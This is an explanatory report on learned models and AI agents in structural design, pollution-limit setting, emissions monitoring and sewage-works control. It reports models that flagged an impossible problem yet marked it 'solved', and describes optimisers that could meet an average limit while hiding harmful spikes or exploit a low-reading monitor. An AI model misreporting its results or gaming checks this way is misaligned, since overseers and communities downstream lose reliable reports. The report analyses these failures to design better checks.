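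If a calculated force is 47 per cent too low, the true force is 1.89 times the calculated one. Today's Eurocode factors for a permanent load and reinforcing bars multiply to only 1.55, or about 1.67 after allowing for the cautious value used for the bars' strength. In the beam example, an error this large would raise the mean load effect from 80 to 151 kNm and cut β from 4.0 to about 0.45, which means roughly one beam in three would fail.

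An independent check could have found the error with very little arithmetic. At a depth of 60 metres, water presses on a wall with about 600 kN per square metre. If a strip of wall 1 metre high spans 4 metres between two joints, the water pushes on it with 2,400 kN, and each joint has to take half of that, 1,200 kN. A computer result of 640 kN per joint would be obviously wrong, however many pieces the model had. These dimensions are invented, but the method is general. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise for engineers based on the Sleipner analysis, includes hand calculations of this type.

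Rerunning the same computer model would have repeated the mistake. The hand calculation helps because it relies on different assumptions, in this case little more than that the forces on a wall at rest must balance. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) therefore calls for more teaching of basic structural mechanics and for better coordination between preliminary design and the full computer analysis.

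### AI in structural design in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now give much of this work to large language models, which read a description of a structure, build a computer model of it and run the analysis. The analysis usually runs on conventional software, so the arithmetic may be right even when the computer model represents the wrong structure.

*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) reports that its agent sometimes added a support at the free end of a beam, apparently because supported ends are more common in training data. If a beam is fixed at one end only and evenly loaded along its length, adding this support would cut the calculated bending moment at the wall to a quarter of its true value. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026), agents averaged 90 per cent accuracy on ten building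 frames. Some of their errors came from assigning properties to the wrong parts of the frame.

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benchmark, in which nine language model configurations each attempted 50 standard structural tasks three times. With only general instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87 per cent of attempts, but it matched the correct structure in only 25 per cent, and the whole task succeeded in 22 per cent. An engineer who saw only that the software had run without errors would have learned very little about whether the structure was right. With specialised tools, guidance and validation, the success rate rose to 82.9 per cent, and the best configuration reached 97.3 per cent.

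Feedback from an outside check can greatly improve structural designs produced by AI. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, tested agents on 44 beams, trusses and frames. Without feedback, 56.8 per cent of the designs met the code limits, and none of the 15 trusses and frames did. When conventional software analysed each design and sent the language model a list of every violation to repair, compliance rose to 98.6 per cent. The six or so runs that still failed were all frames, and the system marked them as failures and left the decision to the engineer.

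Luo and colleagues chose many cases that started with undersized parts, so the 56.8 per cent is not a failure rate for everyday design. The software that guided the repairs also judged the final designs, so if it lacked a rule, a design could break that rule and still count as compliant in the 98.6 per cent figure. The repaired designs used about 6 per cent less material, and the average of their lowest safety factors fell from 10.4 to 6.7. That still leaves a lot of spare strength, but trimming margins makes it more important that the checker is complete.

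A checker also has to notice when the problem itself makes no sense. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports how 14 models handled 30 mechanics problems that each came in two versions, one solvable and one impossible. In one pair, the loads on a beam must lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that shows the end 2.84 mm lower. The models were not warned that some problems were flawed, and they had to end each answer with "solved" or "cannot solve".

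Three models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models, all from Anthropic, together failed to reject 12 of 90. In 11 of those 12 cases, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still reported the original as solved. A person reading the full answer could catch this, but a program that read only the final status would pass the design on. Some older models did much worse. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 valid problems in a separate set but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones, so a model that can solve most valid problems may still fail to reject impossible ones.

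Yang and Wang later retested four models, letting them mark a problem as "flawed" and asking them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. A firm that changes its instructions to catch more errors should therefore check that the model still gets ordinary designs right.

### Who signs the design

Engineering bodies agree that a person remains responsible. The American Society of Civil Engineers states in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) likewise leaves the final decision with the engineer.

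US licensing boards are starting to say what this involves. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its engineers a position statement from NCEES, the national council of such boards, that calls for independent checks of AI results before anyone uses them. The board's letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), notes that the statement is not part of Idaho law. North Carolina's board, in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tells engineers to keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings and the AI's input and output data.

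*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a hypothetical case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, describes an engineer who uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to design changes to groundwater infrastructure, glances over the plans and seals them. The client then finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board concluded that using the tool was acceptable but that sealing the plans after such a cursory review was unethical, because the engineer had not kept "responsible charge" of the work.

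Under NSPE's strict definition of responsible charge, the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design does not count. Read literally, this would bar an engineer from signing a design that an agent produced entirely, even after a careful review. The ethics board's comparison with a junior engineer suggests a workable alternative, in which the engineer sets the constraints at the start and questions the results along the way. The rules may still change, since NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, an event in October 2026, describes a working group that is still gathering views on risks and on gaps in current practice.

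A signature makes a design safer only if the person signing can find the mistakes, and reviewers tend to accept a machine's advice. The UK's Institution of Structural Engineers therefore focuses on how engineers check the work. Its *Calculation models* tells engineers to treat a language model's work like that of an inexperienced junior and not to rely on one as an independent checker. A competent chartered or licensed engineer must do the check and accept responsibility for it.

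Part of the guidance's reasoning is out of date. The guidance, which quotes a ChatGPT answer from June 2025, describes language models as unable to calculate reliably, but seven of the models that Yang and Wang tested solved at least 22 of 25 difficult mechanics problems. The institution's argument about independence does not depend on models being bad at arithmetic, however. It says that for the more demanding categories of check on British roads and bridges, the checker should not use the designer's language model or any tool built on the same underlying model, because both could miss the same errors. Firms have to find out which model each product contains, since many products with different names run on the same one.

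Suppose a designer's model makes a serious mistake in one design out of 100, and a checker misses one such mistake in ten. If the two fail independently, one design in 1,000 passes the check with a serious mistake. If the checker uses the same model and misses all of these mistakes, the rate stays at one in 100. Two models from different companies may have learned some of the same errors from similar training data, so a hand calculation like the one for Sleipner is valuable even when the two models agree.

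## Setting limits on pollutant release

Regulators can set a release limit by working back from the harm a pollutant does, or by requiring a site to match what good equipment achieves. Learned models can help with either method, but the harm-based one relies on a longer chain of estimates, and an error in any of them changes the limit.

### From a harmless dose to a safe concentration

The harm-based route usually begins with animal tests. Toxicologists give groups of rats different daily doses and look for the highest one that causes no detectable harm, the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). If every dose did some harm, they use the lowest dose tested, the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL). They then divide by uncertainty factors to allow for what the test could not show. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), in which the US Environmental Protection Agency sets out the method,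 gives the formula as

reference dose = NOAEL / (UF × MF)

UF is the product of the uncertainty factors, each usually 10. One accounts for differences between people, another for applying animal results to humans, a third for using a short study to predict lifetime effects, and a fourth for using a LOAEL. MF is a modifying factor, normally 1, that reflects the assessors' view of the data.

In EPA's worked example, rats in a 90-day study are unharmed by 5 mg per kilogram of body weight per day but develop fatty livers at 25 mg. The first three factors multiply to 1,000, and the assessors set MF at 0.8 because the study used so many animals. The reference dose is therefore 5/800, or about 0.006 mg/kg per day. If they had only the result at 25 mg, they would include the fourth factor and get about 0.003 mg/kg per day.

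EPA puts the uncertainty in a reference dose at about a factor of ten and concedes that the original choice of factors "appears to have been rather arbitrary", although later data gave it some support. A small study is more likely to miss an effect, which can make a chemical look safer than it is. The National Research Council's *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (2014) prefers the benchmark dose, which comes from a curve fitted to all the results. For many chemicals that cause cancer, EPA assumes that no dose is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

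Regulators then convert the dose into a concentration. Suppose a lifetime rat study of a solvent finds a NOAEL of 7 mg/kg per day. Dividing by 100 gives a reference dose of 0.07 mg/kg per day, or 4.9 mg a day for a person weighing 70 kg. If regulators reserve a fifth of that for drinking water and assume that people drink two litres a day, the limit is 0.49 mg per litre, which they round to 0.5.

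### The river calculation

Now suppose a factory wants to release the solvent into a river that supplies drinking water. The river flows at 5 m³/s and already contains 0.1 mg/L. The factory's effluent, or waste water, flows at 0.5 m³/s. Once the two have mixed, the river must meet the 0.5 mg/L standard. The mass of solvent before mixing equals the mass after it, so the permitted concentration in the effluent is

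[0.5 × (5 + 0.5) − 5 × 0.1] / 0.5 = 4.5 mg/L

This formula should use a low river flow, because a river dilutes effluent least when its flow is low. Most US states have traditionally used the lowest seven-day average flow expected once in ten years. Where nobody has measured a river for long enough, engineers have to estimate that flow, which they can do with a learned model.

If the model predicts a low flow of 6 m³/s when the true figure is 5, the permit limit becomes 5.3 mg/L. At the true low flow, the river will contain (0.5 + 2.65)/5.5 = 0.57 mg/L, about 15 per cent above the standard. The factory could keep to its permit every day, so checking its effluent would not reveal the mistake. If the model predicted 4 m³/s instead, the limit would be 3.7 mg/L and the factory would pay for treatment the river did not need.

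A model's average accuracy can mislead. A 30-year record contains only about three droughts of the severity expected once a decade, so a model could predict flow well on most days but still be wrong about droughts. Past flows also become a poor guide to future ones if farms start taking more water upstream.

Errors in toxicity can matter far more than errors in flow. If the solvent's true reference dose were five times lower, which is within the uncertainty EPA describes, the standard would be 0.1 mg/L. The river already contains that much upstream, so the factory's effluent could contain no more than 0.1 mg/L either.

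Setting limits on air pollution requires a similar calculation, using a dispersion model to estimate how much of a chimney's smoke reaches nearby houses. For a given wind, the concentration at a house is proportional to the emission rate. A fast learned model that underestimated this concentration by 20 per cent would therefore produce a limit 25 per cent too high.

### From good equipment to a limit

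The European Union's revised Industrial Emissions Directive bases limits on what equipment can achieve, and requires "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, and "available" means that a company in the sector could use the technique under economically and technically viable conditions. The European Commission gathers evidence from governments, industry and campaign groups, then publishes the range of emissions that these techniques achieve.

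The permitting authority must set the strictest limit that the site can achieve within that range. EUGINE, EUTurbines and EUROMOT (2024), three associations of engine and turbine makers, quote the article, which bases the limit on the operator's analysis of what is feasible. If the range for the solvent were 2 to 6 mg/L and the analysis showed that the factory could achieve 3 mg/L, the limit would be 3 mg/L.

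This method does not require a reference dose or river flow, so a model's errors have fewer ways to affect the limit. A learned model could still help predict what a site can achieve. But the operator supplies the analysis and would save money if its model made the strict end of the range look unachievable, so the authority needs its own way to check the analysis.

An equipment-based limit may also fail to protect the river, for instance if five factories along it each release 3 mg/L. US permit writers must therefore also check the effect on the water and use a stricter limit if the equipment-based one is not enough. If good equipment achieved only 6 mg/L in the example, the river calculation would lower the limit to 4.5 mg/L.

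Sites regulated by the Industrial Emissions Directive produce 20 per cent of the EU's pollutant emissions to air and water, according to ClientEarth's *Revised EU Industrial Emissions Directive* (2025). The Directive's rules may soon change, because EU lawmakers voted on 1 December 2026 on a package that reopens it. The EEB, a network of environmental groups, argues in *EU lawmakers weaken pollution protections in Omnibus setback* (2026) that the package weakens the protections in the name of simplification.

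### How accurate toxicity models are

More than 100,000 chemicals are on the market, and most lack the data needed to set a reference dose. In *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity*, von Borries, Beckwith and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the lowest harmful dose from a chemical's structure. Their data covered 2,357 chemicals for reproductive and developmental harm and 1,845 for other non-cancer effects.

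The typical error on chemicals held back from training was a factor of about 4 for reproductive harm and 5 for the other effects. The models also give each chemical a range that should contain the measured value 95 per cent of the time. These ranges were about as reliable as intended, but wide. The top of the median range was about 160 times the bottom for reproductive harm and 500 times for the other effects.

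Even without a model, a toxicologist could give a range for a new chemical, because 95 per cent of the known values lie within a factor of 1,000 for reproductive harm and 10,000 for the rest. The models therefore narrow the range about 6-fold for reproductive harm and 20-fold for the rest. This is useful for deciding which chemicals to test first but is a weak basis for a legal limit.

The ranges tend to be widest for the most toxic chemicals, which are rare in the training data. For TCDD, a dioxin, the central estimate was within a factor of three of the reported value, but the range extended from 0.000003 to about 28 mg/kg per day. The training data included TCDD, so a new chemical of this kind could be even harder to predict.

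A cautious regulator could use the bottom of the range, which on average is at least 50 times lower than the central estimate. If the solvent's 0.5 mg/L standard had come from a central estimate, using the bottom of the range would cut it to 0.01 mg/L or less. The stricter standard would protect people if the solvent turned out to be very toxic, but it could shut down a harmless factory.

*In Silico Prediction of Chronic Oral Reference Doses for PIANO Target Analytes* instead predicts EPA's reference dose directly. It reports an uncertainty of about a factor of ten and describes this as acceptable because reference doses are already that uncertain. But the model's error adds to the uncertainty in the values it was trained on. Those values also include the uncertainty factors that EPA's assessors chose, so the model's predictions reflect past decisions about caution as well as toxicology.

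### What regulators accept

The same study claims to meet four of the five principles for validating such models set by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The four include a clearly defined prediction, a transparent method and a stated range of chemicals to which the model applies. The study cannot meet the fifth, a physical or biological explanation of why the model works, which the OECD asks for only where possible. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has long let companies submit model predictions in place of some tests if the model is valid for the chemical and the prediction is adequate for the purpose.

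The US EPA describes using AI to find relevant studies and extract their data for chemical assessments. EHN's *EPA eyes artificial intelligence to speed up chemical safety reviews* reports that the agency is also developing an "AI Chemist Assistant" to help staff assess new chemicals. Researchers quoted in the article warn that incomplete or secret company data could make the results unreliable and hard to reproduce.

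Outsiders can't easily tell how much these tools influence EPA's decisions. US agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI, which includes any system whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect public health. A model that effectively set a release limit would probably qualify. PEER, a group that supports public employees, reports in *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) that EPA has completed such assessments but refused to release them, on the grounds that they are part of its internal deliberations. PEER is appealing, and had also asked for records on AI screening tools used for seven chemicals.

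Language models could draft the permits too. A draft might look complete but repeat the limit set for a similar factory on a larger river, and a reviewer would notice only by redoing the calculation for the smaller river. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports warnings from former US officials that courts may overturn government actions that involved AI. *ToxReason* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models reason about toxicity, warns against using model outputs as standalone evidence for regulation.

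### Who should choose the acceptable risk

EPA's 1993 paper separates risk assessment, the scientific estimate, from risk management, the decision about what to allow. One reference dose can lead to several legal limits, because some US laws require an ample margin of safety while another requires protection "to the extent feasible". Officials also weigh costs, benefits and fairness. EPA adds that whether a dose is above or below the reference dose does not by itself determine whether it is acceptable.

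But the scientific estimate also involves decisions about how cautious to be. In the memo *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, EPA deputy administrator Fotouhi (2026) calls the choice of uncertainty factors and dose-response curves "science policy judgments". The memo moves these choices from the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), EPA's central toxicity programme, to the offices that write regulations. For example, Fotouhi writes that the choice of curve and the use of a cautious statistical limit made the IRIS value for ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment, up to five times stricter.

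The Environmental Defense Fund's *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks* objects that the memo removes the barrier between science and policy. Fotouhi is right that these choices are partly judgements. Dropping one factor of 10 from the rat example would raise the reference dose tenfold without any new data. But that also makes the critics' concern serious, because an office under pressure to cut costs could loosen a limit this way and present the change as science. The same change would be even harder to spot inside a learned model.

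The main reason to let people decide what risk is acceptable is that they can be held accountable. Residents can demand an official's reasons, challenge them in court or vote for a government that will replace the official. A model has no position to lose, and residents may have no power over its developer.

Consultation can also correct the estimate. EPA notes that eating fish may be the main source of exposure at one site even if it matters little nationally. The solvent's standard reserved a fifth of the safe dose for drinking water, but families who eat fish from the river every day might already take in more than the remaining four-fifths. Consulting them is more likely to reveal this than using a model trained on national data. The EU Directive's definition of "the public concerned" includes people likely to be affected by a permit, as well as qualifying health and environmental groups.

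In the US, this protection may shrink. SEJ's *EPA Moves to Curb Public Notice/Comment on State Data Center Air Permits* (2026) describes an EPA proposal that would let states issue air permits for data centres and other projects without public notice or comment, although EPA told ProPublica that any changes to permits or standards must go through a process with public participation. According to Chemnick's *EPA proposal could sideline the public on data center permits* (2026), EPA says the proposal will empower states, while environmentalists say it will silence communities.

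The first argument for giving models a larger role is speed. Bloomberg Law's *EPA, Industry Seek Ways to Speed Chemicals Reviews, Regulations* reports industry complaints that EPA routinely misses its 90-day deadline for new chemicals. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) claims that an AI agent can make safety assessment about ten times more productive with human experts still involved, although the claim comes from authors affiliated with the company concerned. Faster assessment can also protect people, because an unassessed chemical may have no limit.

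Models could also make limits more consistent. EPA's 1993 paper describes scientists in different programmes deriving different acceptable doses for the same chemical. A fixed model would apply one method every time, although any mistake in it would affect every permit. Models could make limits more protective, too, by flagging chemicals that regulators have overlooked. Under the EU Directive, authorities should consider all substances that might do significant harm, including those of emerging concern, but few authorities could test them all.

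These are good reasons to use models for estimates, but none of them requires a model to decide how much risk the people downstream should bear. In the river example, a draft permit could show both limits, 4.5 mg/L for a low flow of 5 m³/s and 5.3 mg/L for 6 m³/s. An official who chose the higher limit would have to explain that choice to the people who drink the water.

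## Measuring and controlling releases with learned models

A release limit works only if someone can tell whether a site complies. At a chimney, this usually requires a gas analyser, but US regulators also accept software that estimates emissions from other readings, and Europe has a technical specification for such software. Some of this software contains learned models, so the rules for approving it are a working precedent for letting a learned model produce a number with legal force. Other learned models adjust the equipment that determines how much pollution leaves the site.

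### Estimating emissions without an analyser

A continuous emissions monitor draws gas from the stack and analyses it, which takes expensive equipment and regular maintenance. A predictive emissions monitoring system (PEMS) instead calculates emissions from readings the plant already takes. It is a soft sensor used for legal compliance. In a gas turbine, for example, nitrogen oxides (NOx) form faster in a hotter flame, so a model can estimate them from temperatures, pressures and shaft speed.

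An emissions model can use physical equations or learn from past measurements. *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions* (2023) compares the two approaches on data from turbine test beds. A learned model made of many small decision trees predicted both NOx and carbon monoxide better, on average, than a chemical model already used in the industry.

The US rules date from EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), issued when no federal rule required anyone to use these systems. Under the current text, EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017), an owner who built the model from physical principles must state the assumptions, and one who fitted it to data must make the data available. Approval then depends mostly on how well the output matches real measurements, and the owner doesn't have to explain how a trained model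 reaches its answers.

### How a model gets its certificate

Before any test, the owner lists the model's inputs, normally at least three, and gives a minimum and maximum for each. These ranges form the operating envelope. If the plant later runs outside it or burns an untested fuel, the model still produces a number, but the owner can't use it to show compliance. In EPA's example, a unit certified at 80 to 100 per cent of its range needs new tests before the owner can rely on the model at 50 per cent.

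Next, testers measure the stack gas with an approved reference method while the model runs. If the site will use the model to show continual compliance with a limit, they make at least nine runs at low, middle and high load, 27 in all. They then calculate the relative accuracy at each load:

relative accuracy = (|d| + |cc|) / RM × 100%, where cc = t · s / √n

Here d is the mean difference between the model and the reference method, RM is the mean of the reference measurements, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of runs. The value of t comes from a table and is 2.306 for nine runs. The confidence term cc allows for the chance that a few lucky runs made the model look more accurate than it is.

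Suppose the reference method averages 60 parts per million (ppm) at middle load and the model reads 3 ppm lower on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2.6 ppm, the confidence coefficient (cc) is 2.306 × 2.6 / 3, or about 2 ppm. The relative accuracy is (3 + 2) / 60, or 8.3 per cent. The model passes, because the specification allows 20 per cent for readings between 10 and 100 ppm. Above 100 ppm it allows 10 per cent, and below 10 ppm the mean difference must be no more than 2 ppm.

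The specification still treats the model in the example as biased, because its mean difference of 3 ppm is larger than the confidence term of 2 ppm and so is unlikely to be due to chance. The owner has to multiply future readings by a correction factor, here 60/57 or about 1.05. Oddly, a noisier model with the same 3 ppm bias would need no correction if its differences varied enough to raise the confidence term to 4 ppm, and its relative accuracy of 11.7 per cent would still pass.

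Two more tests concern variation in the readings. An F-test compares the spread of the model's readings with that of the reference measurements. The two sets must also have a correlation of at least 0.8, so a model that outputs a plausible average regardless of what the plant is doing will fail.

The formula is more lenient where emissions average less than half the legal limit, because the limit then replaces RM in the denominator. With a limit of 150 ppm, the example would score 3.3 per cent instead of 8.3. This is reasonable if the only question is whether the site is under its limit, but it makes the score a weaker measure of the model's accuracy.

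### Keeping the certificate

A PEMS can give wrong results even if its model never changes. If a thermometer drifts and reads 20 degrees too low, the model will calculate the emissions of a cooler flame. The owner must therefore check every input sensor at least daily, for example by comparing it with a duplicate or with related readings. Some systems fill in a value when a sensor fails, but the owner may use that value only with prior approval.

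In most quarters, testers compare the model with a portable analyser for three half-hour periods. Once a year they repeat a nine-run test at normal load. If a model passes every test for a year, the quarterly checks can be replaced by a single mid-year audit, but they resume if it fails. A failed test, an ageing turbine, a new way of running the process or a change to the pollution controls can require the model to be fully certified again within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first.

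All this involves little direct measurement. Each run in the initial test lasts at least 21 minutes, so 27 runs can take under ten hours. The audits in the following year total about eight hours. For the rest of the year, the regulator relies on the envelope and the sensor checks to keep the model in conditions like those of the test.

Power plants that trade emission allowances face a tougher comparison. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that each allowance in the US acid rain programme lets a plant emit one ton of sulphur dioxide, and that plants can sell the allowances they don't need. Measurement errors are therefore worth money. A plant that emitted 10,000 tons with a monitor reading 5 per cent low would use 500 fewer allowances than it should.

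eCFR's *Alternative Monitoring Systems*, Subpart E of Part 75, sets the rules for alternatives to an analyser. The alternative must run beside a certified analyser or reference method for 720 operating hours, with paired readings for at least 90 per cent of them. That is 648 hours, compared with the ten or so that Performance Specification 16 can require. The statistical tests are similar, but the owner may adjust them because each hour's emissions resemble those of the hour before, and 648 such readings contain less information than 648 independent ones. The system must also deliver valid hourly averages for 95 per cent of operating hours over a year.

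Europe's version is *Stationary source emissions* (CEN/TS 17198, 2018), from the European standards committee CEN. It explicitly includes neural networks but excludes plants that clean their exhaust gas after combustion, probably because a filter or scrubber can fail without changing any reading in the furnace.

CEN separates the software that builds models from the model of a particular plant. To certify the software, its maker submits two models of the same industrial process, trained on data from different periods. Both run side by side in a six-month field test, and the testers calculate how far their half-hourly outputs differ. This test is useful for learned models because it can show whether equally good training data from different periods lead to noticeably different emissions estimates. A single comparison with an analyser might not reveal this. The maker must also recertify changes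 to the software, and an accredited laboratory must retest any plant's system that receives them.

The specification is less settled than the American rules. CEN approved it for provisional use. Its certification requirements were to take effect only after a validation project and the creation of a certification service. CEN closed its latest review enquiry in September 2025.

### How far the precedent reaches

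These rules show that a regulator can approve a learned model without understanding how it works internally, by restricting it to tested conditions, checking its inputs and continuing to compare its output with an independent measurement. But each rule depends on having a second way to measure the answer. An analyser can check an estimate of NOx, but no instrument can check a model that helps to set the limit itself.

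The tests also measure performance during ordinary operation, where an error of a few ppm does limited damage. Passing them would not make a model ready for a safety function, which has to work in rare emergencies.

Manufacturers would like to use the approach across whole fleets. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) had operating data from 57 turbines but emissions measurements from only one. They trained a group of neural networks to predict NOx and to score how trustworthy each prediction was. On the measured turbine, the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence had about a third of the average error.

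For the other 56 turbines, the uncertainty ranges were roughly eight times as wide as for familiar data from the measured turbine, even when the software classed the readings as familiar. The software still rated 45 per cent of a sample of these predictions "high trust". On average, about one input to each of these predictions lay outside the training range, which could disqualify the data under the US specification. Potts and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the errors on turbines without measurements. Their score could help a company decide which turbine to test next, but it can't replace testing.

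### From measuring releases to controlling them

Sewage works are the best-studied example of AI that controls releases. Bacteria in the treatment tanks need air to turn ammonium into nitrate, but the air must stop for them to turn the nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas. The blowers that supply the air often use more than half of a works' electricity. Too little air risks exceeding the ammonium limit, while too much wastes electricity and leaves more nitrate in the water.

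Conventional controllers switch the blowers according to fixed thresholds. Engineers set these thresholds when the works opens and rarely update them, so the blowers usually supply more air than necessary. A learned model that forecasts the incoming pollution can reduce this excess.

Drinking-water plants have a similar trade-off with coagulant, a chemical that clumps fine particles together so that filters can catch them. The right dose changes with the condition of the river water. In combustion, a cooler flame produces less NOx but can leave more carbon monoxide, so a controller has to balance the two.

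A combustion controller that gets its NOx reading from a PEMS will also tend to favour settings at which the PEMS reads too low, just as Upadhye's concrete selection favoured mixes whose strength the model had overstated. The PEMS's original certificate would offer little protection, because the testers compared its predictions with stack measurements while people or a conventional controller ran the plant. Running the plant with an optimiser is arguably a new operating mode, which should require a new certification test, though a physical analyser on the stack would be better still.

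### Results from working plants

*Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) examines records from January 2022 to July 2025 for 164 French sewage works run by the water company Veolia. The start-up Purecontrol supplied the AI, which forecasts pollution and the effects of rain and sends set points to each works' existing automation. Because the works adopted the AI at different times, the researchers could compare those that had switched with those still using the usual threshold control.

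With the AI in control full time, electricity use fell by 5.4 per cent over the first ten weeks (95 per cent confidence interval: about 2 to 9 per cent), and spending on electricity fell by 8.2 per cent. But the AI was off 42 per cent of the time after installation, so the average saving from installing it was only 3 per cent. Connection failures accounted for 30 per cent of the lost hours. The works had withdrawn permission during another 46 per cent, and Purecontrol's staff had taken over during the remaining 24 per cent. Leaving out weeks with many of these deliberate interruptions reduced the estimated saving from full-time control to 4.4 per cent.

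The savings don't seem to have made the water dirtier. Average ammonium fell by 0.29 mg/L from 1.73 mg/L, and the odds of meeting the ammonium limit rose by about 79 per cent. A works that used to meet its limit 90 per cent of the time would meet it about 94 per cent of the time. Phosphate did not change significantly. In very heavy rain, works under AI control raised their power use more sharply when the storm hit and returned to normal sooner.

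The compliance result warrants some caution. The works had volunteered, and if staff switch the AI off when treatment is already going badly, some of the worst days will count against the old controls. Even so, this is much better evidence than a single success story. Abitbol and colleagues believe theirs is the first academic study of industrial AI deployed at scale.

Suppliers usually report larger savings. SUEZ's *Driving Energy Efficiency and Operational Control at Elancourt WWTP* claims that its real-time aeration optimiser cut total energy use at one French works by 15 per cent, with full compliance. A cut that large is possible at a works that used to waste a lot of air, but companies choose which sites to write about. A manager planning an installation elsewhere would do better to budget for a 5 per cent saving.

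RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes an AI agent that adjusts the coagulant dose at a Canadian drinking water plant within limits managed by the operators. The company reports 13 per cent lower chemical costs than with manual dosing in 2025. The plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one, which may matter more for safety, since a river can turn muddy well within 12 hours. The cost saving is harder to interpret, because using too little coagulant would also lower costs.

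Simulated results need to be kept separate from measured ones, and the term "full-scale" does not always distinguish them. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) describes operating a "full-scale conventional WWTP", but the plant is a standard computer benchmark. In *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026) modelled a real digester, which turns sludge into gas. They trained their controller on 2.7 years of simulated operation, and it has not run the digester itself. The review *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors* finds the same confusion in research on plants that filter sewage through membranes. The savings measured at full-scale plants came from conventional control, while the projected savings came from simulations and pilot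 studies and were not always due to machine learning.

### When the average is fine and the river is not

An optimiser works on the numbers it receives, and a legal limit is often an average. Imagine a works that must keep a pollutant to a daily average of 100 units. For 23 hours it releases 60 units, and for one hour it releases 1,020:

(23 × 60 + 1 × 1,020) / 24 = 100

The works has met the average limit exactly, but fish that can survive a day at 100 may not survive an hour at 1,020. This can happen without anyone planning it. If electricity is very expensive for one hour a day, the cheapest way to meet the average may be to treat the water slightly better than necessary for 23 hours and barely treat it during the expensive hour.

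The usual check could miss the bad hour. A composite sample, which mixes small amounts of water taken through the day, would read 100 if the flow were steady. Single samples taken every ten days at random hours would have about a one in five chance of missing the bad hour for a whole year. Samples always taken at ten in the morning would never detect a bad hour at seven in the evening.

Some of these conditions existed at the French works. Under AI control, electricity use dropped by about 20 per cent as the expensive hours began, and the works had to test for ammonium and nitrate only once every ten days. Abitbol and colleagues found signs that treatment had not suffered. The tanks spent more time in the target range for redox potential, a measure of how much oxygen is available, and ammonium fell most at the times when it had been highest. But such infrequent samples can't rule out short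 peaks.

The obvious remedy is to add a short-term cap alongside the average, such as no hour above 150 units. A runtime guard could enforce this cap directly on the controller. Designers can also have the optimiser penalise the square of each hour's release. The day with the spike then gets a penalty of 1,123,200, compared with 240,000 for 24 steady hours at 100 units.

The averaging period also matters. If each calendar day is averaged separately, a works could put one bad hour just before midnight and another just after. Each day would average 100, but the river would get two hours in a row at 1,020. A rolling 24-hour average would reach 140 and show the breach.

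Missing data can hide a spike even more completely. If the bad hour falls outside a PEMS's operating envelope and the site drops it, the other 23 hours average 60. The 95 per cent rule in Part 75 would still let a plant that ran all year lose 438 hours of data, which is why eCFR also requires the owner to account for missing data. Counting each missing hour at a deliberately high value removes any advantage in losing it.

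Some calculations of the benefits of AI control leave out harmful emissions. Isle Utilities' *Real-Time N₂O Control Helps Utilities Reduce Wastewater Climate Emissions* reports that nitrous oxide makes up as much as 80 per cent of a sewage works' greenhouse emissions and is about 275 times as potent as carbon dioxide. How much the bacteria produce depends partly on aeration. In the French study, full-time AI control saved about 22.8 kg of carbon dioxide a week at each works, counting only electricity. An extra 83 grams of nitrous oxide a week would cancel that saving. The AI may just as well have reduced nitrous oxide, but the electricity figures can't show whether it did.

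Measuring greenhouse gas emissions at a wastewater works makes it possible to control both the emissions and energy use. Isle Utilities' *Cutting Wastewater GHGs* reports that a trial at the Beaurade works in Rennes showed that large savings in energy and greenhouse gases don't necessarily need new infrastructure. The trial's success criteria were fixed in advance.

Independent sampling helps with all of these problems, including ones the designers did not foresee. The regulator or an outside laboratory should choose the sampling times, and the controller should not have access to the schedule. Readings from at least one instrument should also be kept out of the controller's inputs and training data. If those readings start to diverge from the numbers the AI is optimising, the engineers have a reason to inspect the river.

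## Deciding how much risk reduction may rest on AI

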